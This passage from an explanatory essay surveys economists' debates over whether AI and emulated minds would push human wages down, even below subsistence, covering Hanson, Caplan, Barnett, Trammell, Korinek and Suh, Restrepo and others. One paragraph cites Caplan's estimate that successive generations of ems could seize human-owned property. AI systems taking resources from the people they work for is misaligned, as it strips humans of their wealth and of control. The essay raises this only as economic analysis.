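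In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) expected that some emulated minds (ems) would let anyone copy them and run them on any job. Employers would then pay extra for another em only insofar as it was better than the free ones. Open-weight models are now the free alternative among AI systems. The wider profit margin that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could partly be a rent it earns because its models are better than the open ones, though some of that margin has to pay for training.

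### Does it matter whether the workers are free?

Hanson thinks wages would fall to the same level whether ems were free or owned. A free em borrows the price of its hardware and repays the lender out of its wages, while an enslaved em's owner buys the hardware and keeps the wages. Either way, someone profits from another copy as long as its work sells for more than the copy costs, so the population stops growing at the same point.

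Low wages would also leave little profit in slavery. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* takes this argument from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. A landowner gains from forced labour only if a free worker would cost much more than the worker's keep. By 1300 Europe was crowded, wages were low, and serfdom had withered away. In the sixteenth century Russia expanded into the steppe, land became plentiful and workers scarce, and the ruling class tied peasants to the land so that they couldn't bargain for more. Hanson applies this to an em that costs 10 dollars a year to create. If free ems earn 100 dollars a year, someone who makes a hidden slave copy gains 90. If they earn 11, the gain is one dollar. (Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, disputes a longer summary of the history of slavery that Hanson had posted, and calls some of its statements simply wrong.)

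Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks ownership matters more than this. He expects owners to copy the most docile people and drive them with threats. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for routine physical work, and that fear of pain doesn't drive the world's most productive people. Caplan replies in *The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that this research covers workers who are free to quit. As a counterexample, he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

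Caplan is right about the limits of the research, though a single weapons programme doesn't show that terror usually works on people doing difficult jobs. If terror does work, an owner gets more work from the same hardware than a free em would do, and the price of a given amount of work falls further. Hanson's claim that the result is the same therefore holds only if free and owned ems are equally productive.

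### Where Caplan agrees and where he doesn't

Caplan mostly agrees with Hanson about wages. After a conversation with him, Caplan wrote at Econlib (2011) that wages would fall to subsistence for both people and robots, because intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. He expected people to live well anyway, because they would own the land, the capital and the robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist known for predicting abundance. In a second post at Econlib (2011), he conceded that anyone who owned nothing but their labour would be poor, but thought that even a token amount of other property would make a person rich by current standards.

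Caplan and Hanson disagree about who would end up with the money. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan expects ems to remain slaves who own nothing, leaving all wealth with humans, while Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly. Caplan also argues that Hanson's own assumptions put human property in danger. In his criticism of the book at Econlib, he supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing what humans own. Fast ems would live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and a hundred generations would raise the chance to about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, that people would keep their wealth. This leaves a large gap in the case for optimism, because people without wages would depend almost entirely on their property.

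Hanson and Caplan disagree most sharply about growth. Hanson assumed in the book that an em economy would double every month. One of his reasons was that existing 3D printers could make half their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. He also extrapolated from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan considers monthly doubling wildly implausible, because zoning, natural resources and any task that ems do badly could each hold the economy back. He says at Econlib (2016) that output will never double even in a year. Hanson answers that people overcame similar obstacles before each of the earlier jumps. Caplan counters that monthly doubling would require overcoming new bottlenecks faster and faster.

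Caplan's argument is more convincing, since a machine that can copy itself in five weeks is far from enough to make a whole economy double that quickly. But slow growth wouldn't necessarily protect wages. A shortage of chips would keep wages up, but a shortage of land or building permits would make them fall faster than they would in a booming economy.

### What carries over to trained models

In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that wages would fall and the economy would grow fast with any factory-made machine that people can copy and that can do most jobs. His predictions about ems' friendships, personalities and working lives applied only if the machine was an emulation.

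Zhu (2026) reaches a result similar to Hanson's for today's AI agents, arguing that nearly free copying doesn't by itself push wages to zero. Agents use compute to do work, so where they can replace people, the price of compute determines how far wages can fall. The hardware cost of running an AI worker also has more room to fall than in Hanson's model. Hanson assumed that nobody would understand an em's brain well enough to simplify it, so its running cost could fall only as computers got cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Developers can also make trained models smaller and more efficient, which is one reason the cost of the same performance has fallen much faster.

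Hanson's lawyer had to consent to being copied, but the operator of a trained model can start a copy without asking whether it would find life worth living, so no minimum income limits how far wages can fall. The price of AI work still has to exceed the hardware cost by enough to attract a competitor, but that competitor is now a second developer rather than a second lawyer. Competing with the best AI model takes a new training run, which can cost far more than scanning and educating another em lawyer. If few companies will pay for that, the price of AI work could stay further above the hardware cost than Hanson expected.

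Perfect substitution is the hardest of Hanson's assumptions to apply to trained models. An em can do whatever its original could do, so good ems of a few hundred talented people could compete for almost every desk job as soon as they existed. Trained models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Hanson's version with a range of jobs is a better guide. In that version, human wages eventually fall with the price of computers only if there is a limit to how much better people are at the jobs machines haven't yet taken. Without a limit, wages can keep rising however cheap the hardware becomes, as long as people's advantage grows quickly enough from one job to the next.

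## Could human wages fall below what a person needs to live?

If AI copies can do everything a person does, wages for that work fall with the cost of running the copies, and can fall below the cost of food and shelter. Barnett made the fullest case for this in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new kinds of job that appear later. Barnett assumes that AGI can multiply faster than some other input that production needs, but not that it is smarter than people.

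### Adding land to the formula

Barnett adds land, W, to the output formula:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

The exponents add up to 1 because doubling labour, capital and land should exactly double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. A second Earth with the same people, machines and land would presumably produce as much as the first. But investors can't double the land. If only labour and capital double, output less than doubles (decreasing returns to scale), because each worker has less land to work with. W can also stand for other fixed factors, such as minerals.

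The wage formula gains the same term:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

If a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the exponent on labour is −0.4, so ten times as much labour multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. If capital also grows tenfold, that multiplies the wage by a further 10^0.3, for a combined effect of 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The wage is proportional to A, so better technology can offset either fall.

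| What grows | Wage compared with before | Improvement in technology that restores it | Time needed at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, tenfold | 40% | 2.5-fold | 93 years |
| Labour and capital, tenfold | 79% | 1.26-fold | 23 years |
| Labour and capital, a thousandfold | 50% | 2-fold | 70 years |

In the earlier example, people earned 40 dollars an hour and needed 5 to live. By this formula, wages fall from 40 to 5 when there is about 180 times as much labour and the same amount of capital. If capital keeps pace with labour, the same fall takes about a billion times as much of both. A shortage of land therefore lowers wages far more slowly than a shortage of factories, machines and roads.

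### Soon, or in the long run

Barnett therefore considers two time horizons. In the near term, the number of AI workers could grow faster than the factories and infrastructure they work with. The world's workforce is about 3.6 billion people, so 180 times as much labour is about 650 billion workers. Li and Bye's highest estimate was that two years' output of chips would be equivalent to about 700 million workers. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 700 million would become 650 billion in less than six years. Wages wouldn't fall that quickly, since today's copies can't do most physical work and other investment would continue in the meantime. But there would be very little time to build enough railways and power stations to keep pace.

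AI workers could also help build the power stations, and they could do research, which would raise A. Barnett therefore thinks wages may well hold up or even rise for many years after companies widely adopt AGI, as wages did after the Industrial Revolution.

Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, land and energy become the limit, and each additional copy lowers the wage even if capital grows as fast as the number of workers. Wages stop falling only when they just cover the cost of running the cheapest kind of worker.

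That may be a long way off, and Barnett thinks technology is still far from its physical limits. The timing depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. If labour and capital doubled every year, they would grow a billionfold in 30 years. If they doubled every 25 years, the same growth would take about 750 years.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds are a personal judgement, not a result of the formula. Barnett considers the first figure somewhat low. It allows for the possibility that technology will keep complementing human labour, that laws will protect some jobs, that customers will prefer to deal with people, and that people will be slow to trust AI with management and government. In *Life after work* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil again predicted that full automation would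 make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but they expected most people to be much better off anyway because of income other than wages.

### How much depends on land?

Trammell thinks people are too quick to conclude that full automation must lower wages. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) finds that theory reliably predicts a fall only if there are decreasing returns to scale and machines are close to perfect substitutes for people. When robots that can do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity enter a single trade, pay in that trade falls because the extra workers push down the price of what it produces. But if robots enter every trade at once and land isn't scarce, a kilowatt-hour produces so many valuable things that the power company can charge a lot for it, so people's pay doesn't have to fall. Barnett replied that decreasing returns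 and near-perfect substitution were almost exactly the conditions in the original article.

They differ more in emphasis than in theory. Trammell thinks that decreasing returns are weak today because natural resources receive only a small share of income. As one indication, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) puts mining at 1.2 per cent of American output. If c is 0.012 instead of 0.1, multiplying labour and capital by a thousand lowers the wage by only 8 per cent. But mining's share leaves out the rent on farmland and city land. Barnett's formula also holds land's share of income constant. If machines can't easily substitute for land, that share rises as land gets scarcer, and wages fall faster than the formula predicts.

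Even without a shortage of land, robots can lower wages if they are cheap enough. In one of Trammell's examples, investors can buy either robots that work like people or equipment that both people and robots use. If equipment earns a third of all income, investors end up giving each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot. Suppose each worker has $200,000 worth of equipment today. If robots cost $400,000, equipment per worker and the wage don't change. If they cost $1 million, few robots are worth building until equipment per worker has risen to $500,000, which raises the wage by 36 per cent. If they cost $50,000, investors buy so many robots that equipment per worker falls to $25,000 and the wage halves. The wage then stays at that level unless technology improves or robots become more expensive relative to equipment.

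Investors may also stop buying tools for people. Trammell considers an economy where some factories need human workers and others run on machines alone. As the machine-only factories get more productive, capital moves to them, leaving human workers with less equipment. If capital earns a third of the income in the factories that employ people, a fourfold improvement in the machine-only ones halves human wages. To keep wages from falling, technology that makes people more productive would have to double its effect over the same period. Cheap copies could therefore push wages very low well before land runs out, but only if the tools people use improve much more slowly than machines that work alone.

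### A race between automation and investment

Barnett's formula assumes that AI can already do every job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how the economy gets there. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. On the tasks they can do, one unit of capital does the same work as one person. The tasks are complements, meaning plenty of one can't easily make up for a lack of another.

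Suppose there are ten units of capital for each worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Set the wage with no automation at 1. Korinek and Suh's equations then give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

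Wages rise at first because machines do the easy tasks in large amounts, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also crowds people into fewer tasks, and after about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, this crowding lowers wages more than the extra output raises them. At 91 per cent, there are ten automated tasks for every human one, the same as the ratio of capital to workers. From then on, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

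The more capital there is per worker, the more tasks machines can take over before human labour stops being scarce. If machines can do 99 per cent of tasks, labour stays scarce as long as there are more than 99 units of capital per worker. Capital therefore has to grow at least as fast as the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With Korinek and Suh's settings, capital eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If firms automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run. If they automate 9 per cent, wages grow by 18 per cent, the fastest possible rate. If they automate 15 per cent, wage growth falls to 6 per cent, and above an automation rate of 18 per cent, wages collapse and don't recover.

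These growth rates assume that there is always a harder task for people to do. If there is a hardest one, machines eventually reach it, and no amount of saving can prevent the collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
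| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with hard ones left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year even though wages have collapsed. In the last scenario, wages recover because investment catches up and makes labour scarce again, so someone who lost a job in year 3 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that human work was finished.

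Wages can collapse in these scenarios without falling below subsistence. With Korinek and Suh's settings, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, so a person who earned $40 an hour would earn about $14. Korinek and Suh choose settings that resemble today's economy and then ask what happens when machines can fully replace people. Trammell argues that the resulting figure is arbitrary, because different and equally reasonable choices about what to hold constant could produce almost any final wage.

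Wages fall further when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10 per cent of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and human labour is no longer scarce after 25. The final wage is 0.14, a tenth of the 1.4 in the main model. The same reduction would cut a wage of 40 dollars an hour to 4 dollars, less than the 5 dollars a person needed in the earlier example.

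The figure of 0.14 is the yearly cost of a machine that does one person's work, made up of the 4 per cent return that savers require and the 10 per cent of its value that the machine loses each year. Without a fixed factor, the machine earns 0.5 however many others there are, so wages never fall to its cost. A fixed factor makes each new machine earn less than the last, and investors stop adding machines when their earnings only just cover that cost. Hanson's model, where the exponents also add up to less than 1, has the same outcome.

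Faster technological progress could reverse the fall. In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines also do research, technology improves faster and faster, and wages eventually rise without limit. Infinite wages are impossible, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to eventually slow both production and research, but they leave modeling the two effects together to others. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that pay for human work need not vanish as the last human tasks disappear, if capital or the technology that makes people more productive grows fast enough. Barnett's near-term forecast depends on whether technology improves fast enough to offset scarcity, which none of these models settles.

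Workers wouldn't all be affected at the same time. In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, people differ in the hardest task they can do. Once machines can do a worker's hardest task, that worker earns the same wage as a machine, while a shrinking group with rarer skills earns more and more. The average wage could stay high even after many people could no longer live on what they earn.

Korinek and Suh also estimate how much output would be lost by preventing the collapse. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone until year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

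### What happened to horses

*Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman 2026) recounts that the economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines were no threat to workers, but had changed his mind by 1821. In the twentieth century, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which were indispensable in 1910 but had lost almost all their jobs by 1960.

The analogy is useful partly because horses benefited from new technology for so long. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet canals didn't reduce overall demand for horses, because people shipped far more goods. Railways cut daily coach services between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English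 transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Engines then replaced horses for nearly all work. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The change took decades, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. A forecast based on the horse's record up to 1900 would have been badly wrong.

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that people are in a much better position than horses were. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, while AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better, or worse, at others. Even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2. Tabarrok also points out that people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor,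 and that people will own the AI and can spend the profits on things that other people make.

The difference in skills is a good reason to expect a slower and more uneven decline, though Tabarrok concedes that the gap could narrow if robotics advanced greatly while AI's intelligence stopped improving. The point about technology is less convincing, since canals made horses far more productive, but this helped horses only until a machine could do the work without them. People are much more adaptable, so this may happen to them much later, or not at all.

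A more important difference between horses and people is that horses had owners, who stopped breeding them when they cost more to keep than their work was worth. A person whose wage falls below subsistence can still live on savings, support from relatives or a pension. The horse analogy is therefore a better guide to what an employer would pay for human work than to what would happen to people.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't set a wage

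Some economists reply that people will always have useful work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if doing it means giving up less other output than it would for another worker. Even a person who is worse than AI at everything therefore has a comparative advantage in something.

Horses had a comparative advantage too. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre or carry 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, and a tractor can plough five acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles to plough an acre, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should do the ploughing. Its work frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles. At 20 cents a ton-mile, that is worth 2 dollars a day, so a farmer will keep a horse that costs 1.50 dollars a day. If more tractors push the price of freight down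 to 10 cents, the horse's work is worth only a dollar a day, and the farmer gets rid of the horse even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people can keep well-paid jobs even when AI is better at them. In his example, an AI doctor using a certain amount of compute provides 1,000 dollars' worth of care in an hour, while a human doctor provides 200. But the same compute could do 2,000 dollars' worth of electrical engineering in that hour. It would therefore earn more in engineering than in medicine, so the human doctor keeps the job despite being a fifth as productive.

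The doctor's wage depends on what else the compute could do. A fifth of the compute could do an hour of the doctor's work, but it is worth 400 dollars in engineering, so a clinic is better off paying a person up to 200 dollars. If companies build so many chips that the best remaining use of the whole amount is worth only 20 dollars, the fifth that replaces the doctor will cost 4 dollars, and no clinic will pay a person more than that. The doctor will still have a comparative advantage in medicine, and trade will still benefit both sides.

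Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade between people and machines in general, but doesn't determine how much people's work can buy, and that amount can keep falling. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs either.

Smith argues that abundant compute would not make people's work nearly worthless. As AI makes society richer, people find more valuable things for it to do, so using compute for ordinary jobs stays expensive. This is a good reason to think compute will never be free, but the price per unit can fall a long way while total spending rises. Epoch AI's price data, discussed earlier, show the cost of a given level of AI performance falling 13-fold a year even while chips were scarce.

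Smith's argument depends on AI being limited by something that people don't need to live, such as chips. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which suggests that compute could stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy. But if energy or land limits AI, the owners of data centres compete with everyone else for it and could push the price of food beyond what people can pay. When Noahpinion republished the essay in 2026, Smith explained that he had described well-paid jobs for everyone as possible, not certain. He also argued for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

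## What could keep human wages up if AI can do every job?

In Noah Smith's example, a doctor kept a job because the compute that could have replaced the doctor was worth more in engineering. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo applies the same idea to a model of a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. In the model, people still earn wages, on average at least as high as before AI.

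### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing with no more of it than it has now. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics belong here. (People usually use "bottleneck" for a small step that AI can't do. Restrepo's bottlenecks are jobs that an economy has to give to AI if it is to keep growing.)

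Only a limited number of people can do bottleneck work. As compute grows, the rest of the economy outgrows the amount of this work they can do, and the price of their work rises until it is worth using compute to do it. AI therefore eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. It may never do some of the supplementary work, because there is always a better use for the compute.

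This changes how people contribute to output. In the formulas used so far, labour and capital multiply each other, so more machines make each worker more productive. Once AI does all kinds of bottleneck work, labour and compute simply add up. If an hour of a person's work would take 10 units of compute, the person frees 10 units to do something else. Leaving aside the supplementary work that only people do, output is

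Y = A × (Q + n × H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the number of people, n is the compute needed to do one person's work, and A is what one unit of compute adds to output. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so A stays the same however much compute there is. People who can do several jobs take the one that would need the most compute, because that is where they save the most.

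One more person adds n × A to output, and under competition that is what a person earns. Since A is also the price at which compute rents,

wage = compute needed to do one person's work × rental price of compute

People who do supplementary work that AI has left alone earn less than this, or it would pay to automate their jobs too.

The wage doesn't depend on Q, but the labour share does. If there is just enough compute to replace everyone, people receive half of all income. With ten times as much compute they receive 9 per cent, and with a thousand times as much, 0.1 per cent. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. (Li and Bye's estimates were far higher because today's agents use much less compute than a brain is estimated to, and can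 do much less.) But the long-run limit on computing may be around 10^54 calculations a second, which would leave people with almost none of the world's income. Output would barely fall if half of them stopped working, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

### An example with current prices

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so it would take ten to match the lower estimate for a brain and a thousand to match the higher one.

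| Chips needed to do one person's work | Wage at $2.74 per chip | Wage at $3.53 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (one DeepSeek agent in the test described earlier) | $1.96 | $2.52 |
| 10 (lower brain estimate) | $27.40 | $35.30 |
| 1,000 (higher brain estimate) | $2,740 | $3,530 |

The range is far too wide for a forecast. It also shows that the rental price matters much less than how efficiently AI turns computing into work. The first row applies only to work that such an agent can already do as well as a person.

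### What better algorithms do to the wage

In the middle row, a worker earns $27.40 because replacing them takes ten chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for this job alone, the wage falls to $13.70. If algorithms halve the compute needed for every job, each chip produces twice as much, so operators bid its rental price up to $5.48. Replacing the worker then takes five chips instead of ten, but each costs twice as much, so the wage stays at $27.40. If algorithms halve the compute needed for every job except this one, replacing the worker still takes ten chips, and the wage rises to nearly $54.80.

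Better algorithms lower a person's wage only if they improve faster at that person's job than at other work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves unevenly like this. AI can replace people who do routine coding, translation or data processing, and their wages fall even as total output rises. Pay rises in line with output for doctors, teachers and others who neither build AI nor compete with it, and faster still for people who build AI. But if AI could do every job, everyone would have to compete with it, including the doctors and teachers.

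The price of chips and the price of what they produce can move separately. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during the year. A fall in token prices therefore doesn't by itself show that compute is losing value or that wages in general are about to fall.

### Whether anything besides compute is scarce

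Restrepo's claim that average wages can't fall comes from a thought experiment in which some workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, leave to produce things the old way in a zone without AI. Under constant returns to scale, they earn the old average wage there. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding to it, which is their current wage. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their move can't raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high, on average, as the old ones.

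Individual workers can still lose pay, because a rare skill earns extra only until AI can do that work. If a shortage of compute delays automation, Restrepo expects a gradual adjustment, because workers can move bit by bit to the jobs that remain. If compute is plentiful and the delay comes from a lack of good enough algorithms, a single advance can suddenly cut a whole group's pay.

Restrepo acknowledges that the thought experiment fails if the economy needs some other finite resource, because people in the zone would have to compete with AI for it. Benzell and Fradkin make the same objection on their economics podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell compares Restrepo's zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, and points out that a powerful AI might take the wood first. Restrepo answers that AI would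 help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and land rents added together would still rise. Landowners would benefit, but someone with nothing to sell except their labour could still end up poorer.

Restrepo and Barnett differ mainly on whether each extra unit of compute keeps adding the same amount to output. In Restrepo's model it does, so the rental price of compute settles at a fixed level. Barnett assumes that land is fixed, so each unit adds less than the one before, and the rental price keeps falling and pulls wages down. In the earlier example, a person needs 5 dollars an hour. A worker whose work ten chips can do earns less than that once a chip rents for under 50 cents an hour. Data centres could postpone this by using land that people don't want or by floating at sea, but they would still need energy and materials.

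Trammell's analysis of full automation covers both models. It depends on returns to scale and on how easily machines can substitute for people:

| If labour and capital both double, output | Close but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

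Barnett's long-run forecast belongs in the top right cell and Restrepo's model in the one below it. The middle column shows how much even a little complementarity can matter. In one of Trammell's examples, output is (√K + √L)². With one unit of labour (L), increasing capital (K) from 1 to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11, although labour's share of output falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

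When Barnett commented in February 2025 that the two of them seemed to agree, Trammell replied that it was also important to consider economies with constant returns and several uses for capital, or with slightly imperfect substitutes. Another reader asked why their conclusions sounded so different. Barnett answered that the conditions for very low wages were fairly plausible, and that Trammell either thought them less likely or had set aside the question of how likely they were. Trammell said he had set it aside, and that he might even be more pessimistic than Barnett, because investment could shift to machines that work alone. It is still unclear how scarce land and energy will be, how closely machines will substitute for people, and where investors will put their money.

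Economists' guesses differ just as widely. Benzell gave a 70 per cent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and raised it to 71 per cent after working through Restrepo's paper. Barnett gave a 2 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 100 years. These are personal judgements about slightly different periods, but it is unlikely that both are right.

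### Should AI count as labour or capital?

One critic who replied to Barnett argues that AI could just as well count as extra capital, which raises wages, as extra labour, which lowers them. Companies buy chips and software as they once bought looms. Power looms replaced weavers and trains replaced wagon drivers, yet wages rose because the machines still needed operators, lower prices increased demand, and new industries appeared. The critic expects AI to have the same effect, with programmers and writers managing AI teams and many more people starting companies because AI employees are cheap and easy to manage.

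Calling AI capital doesn't settle whether wages would stay up, though. Restrepo treats it as capital and still finds that it stops raising wages once it can do all the essential work by itself. The looms raised weavers' productivity because somebody had to run them. The critic's forecast is plausible as long as AI teams need human managers, but the critic doesn't explain what would keep wages up afterwards. When AI can run companies too, the critic expects people to act as a kind of board of directors for the economy and to live on what they own. That is a reason to expect owners to live comfortably even if wages are low.

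### Compute kept for more valuable uses

Smith's doctor keeps the job only while compute stays scarce, and the current rental price is weak evidence of how long that will last. By the earlier calculation, an H100 costs about 78 cents an hour to buy and power, but it rents for $2.74. Some of the difference covers buildings, networking and staff, and some comes from the shortage of chips. If competition brought the rental price down to 78 cents, the worker who competes with ten chips would earn $7.80 an hour instead of $27.40.

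Shortages can end abruptly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026, after years in which the industry assumed demand was insatiable. A few weeks of falling prices don't prove that the shortage is over, but relying on it for a wage would be a considerable risk.

In Restrepo's model, the value of compute falls as more becomes available, until it reaches its final level. While AI is taking over one of a worker's possible jobs, that worker's pay falls at the same rate as the value of compute. Pay can recover when the worker moves to a job that AI hasn't yet taken. Once AI has reached the last of these jobs, the worker earns only the cost of the compute that could do that job. Scarcity of compute can therefore delay and soften the fall in wages, but it protects them permanently only if each additional chip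 remains nearly as useful as the last.

### Physical work

Picking up a cup is easy for a person and hard for a machine, while long division is the reverse. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to Restrepo's model and estimates that reasoning tasks take 10^11 to 10^13 calculations a second, while skilled physical tasks take 10^15 to 10^18. Physical workers would therefore be much more expensive to replace than desk workers.

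If machines can never do some essential physical task, people keep a fixed share of income forever. In Bara's example, half of income goes to thinking and half to physical work. When compute grows a hundredfold, output grows tenfold, and so do the wages of the people who do the physical work, because AI can't work without them.

The weak point is the claim that machines could never do this work. Human bodies already do it on about 100 watts, so it is hard to see why no machine ever could. If the work only needs a very large amount of compute, growth eventually supplies enough, and the labour share goes to zero as in the original model. Bara also considers a more plausible case, in which compute stops growing before then.

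Bara's example has AI taking over physical work after 92 years, but it mistakenly puts the world's AI capacity at 10^22 calculations a year. Bara earlier gives the same number per second, which would shorten the time to about 6 years. The example also covers replacing only the equivalent of 500,000 full-time workers. Replacing the world's 3.6 billion would take about 50 years if compute grew by 22 per cent a year, as Bara assumes, or 8 years if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year. These estimates are only for the computing power. Building the billions of robots needed could easily take longer.

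Physical jobs might also pay less than it would cost to replace the workers with machines. If it took a thousand chips to replace a plumber, a plumber could in principle charge $2,740 an hour before customers turned to machines. But people who had lost office jobs could train as plumbers, and their competition would keep the price far below that.

### Buyers who prefer a person

Some customers may want a human therapist, waiter or priest even if a machine does the job equally well. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. An AI therapist could have the skills of the best therapists in the world, know its patient perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour. Parents probably wouldn't keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical team because it lacked the human touch. In Restrepo's view, enough extra compute makes up for whatever a machine lacks, so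 the preference means that replacing a person takes more compute, but it doesn't make replacement impossible.

This is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less so when the person doing the work is part of what the customer is buying. Benzell's example is the pidyon haben, a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver shekels to a kohen, a member of the priestly family, for a firstborn son. A machine can't become a kohen through more computing power. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether it counted.

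Jobs for which buyers insist on humans could support high wages if people spent enough on them. Benzell puts labour's present share of income at about 60 per cent. If buyers insisted on humans for 5 per cent of what the economy produces, and everyone worked in those jobs, output would have to grow twelvefold for the average wage to return to its old level. That would take about eight years in Hanson's version of this case, where output doubles every 27 months.

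People might not go on spending 5 per cent of a much larger income on human services. Fradkin points out that the world needs only so many live music performances. If spending on them stopped growing, wages would stop growing too, and people who turned to singing after losing other jobs would compete for the same audiences. The preference for human services is also likely to weaken when they cost many times more than a machine's.

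### Checking the work and taking responsibility

A company might have AI do all its work and still need people to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the need for checking will hold back the economy more than any lack of intelligence. Having AI do a task gets cheaper as the price of compute falls, but verifying the result still depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and coding assistants caught on first, since people can check a short answer, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier projects, they expect more of the income to go to people who can verify results and to firms that will pay if something goes wrong.

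These people would be in the position of the supervisors in the first worked example, who each oversaw 50 copies and earned about 183 dollars an hour. Their pay depends on how many copies one person can check:

| Copies each person can check | Value of a copy's hour | Pay per hour of checking |
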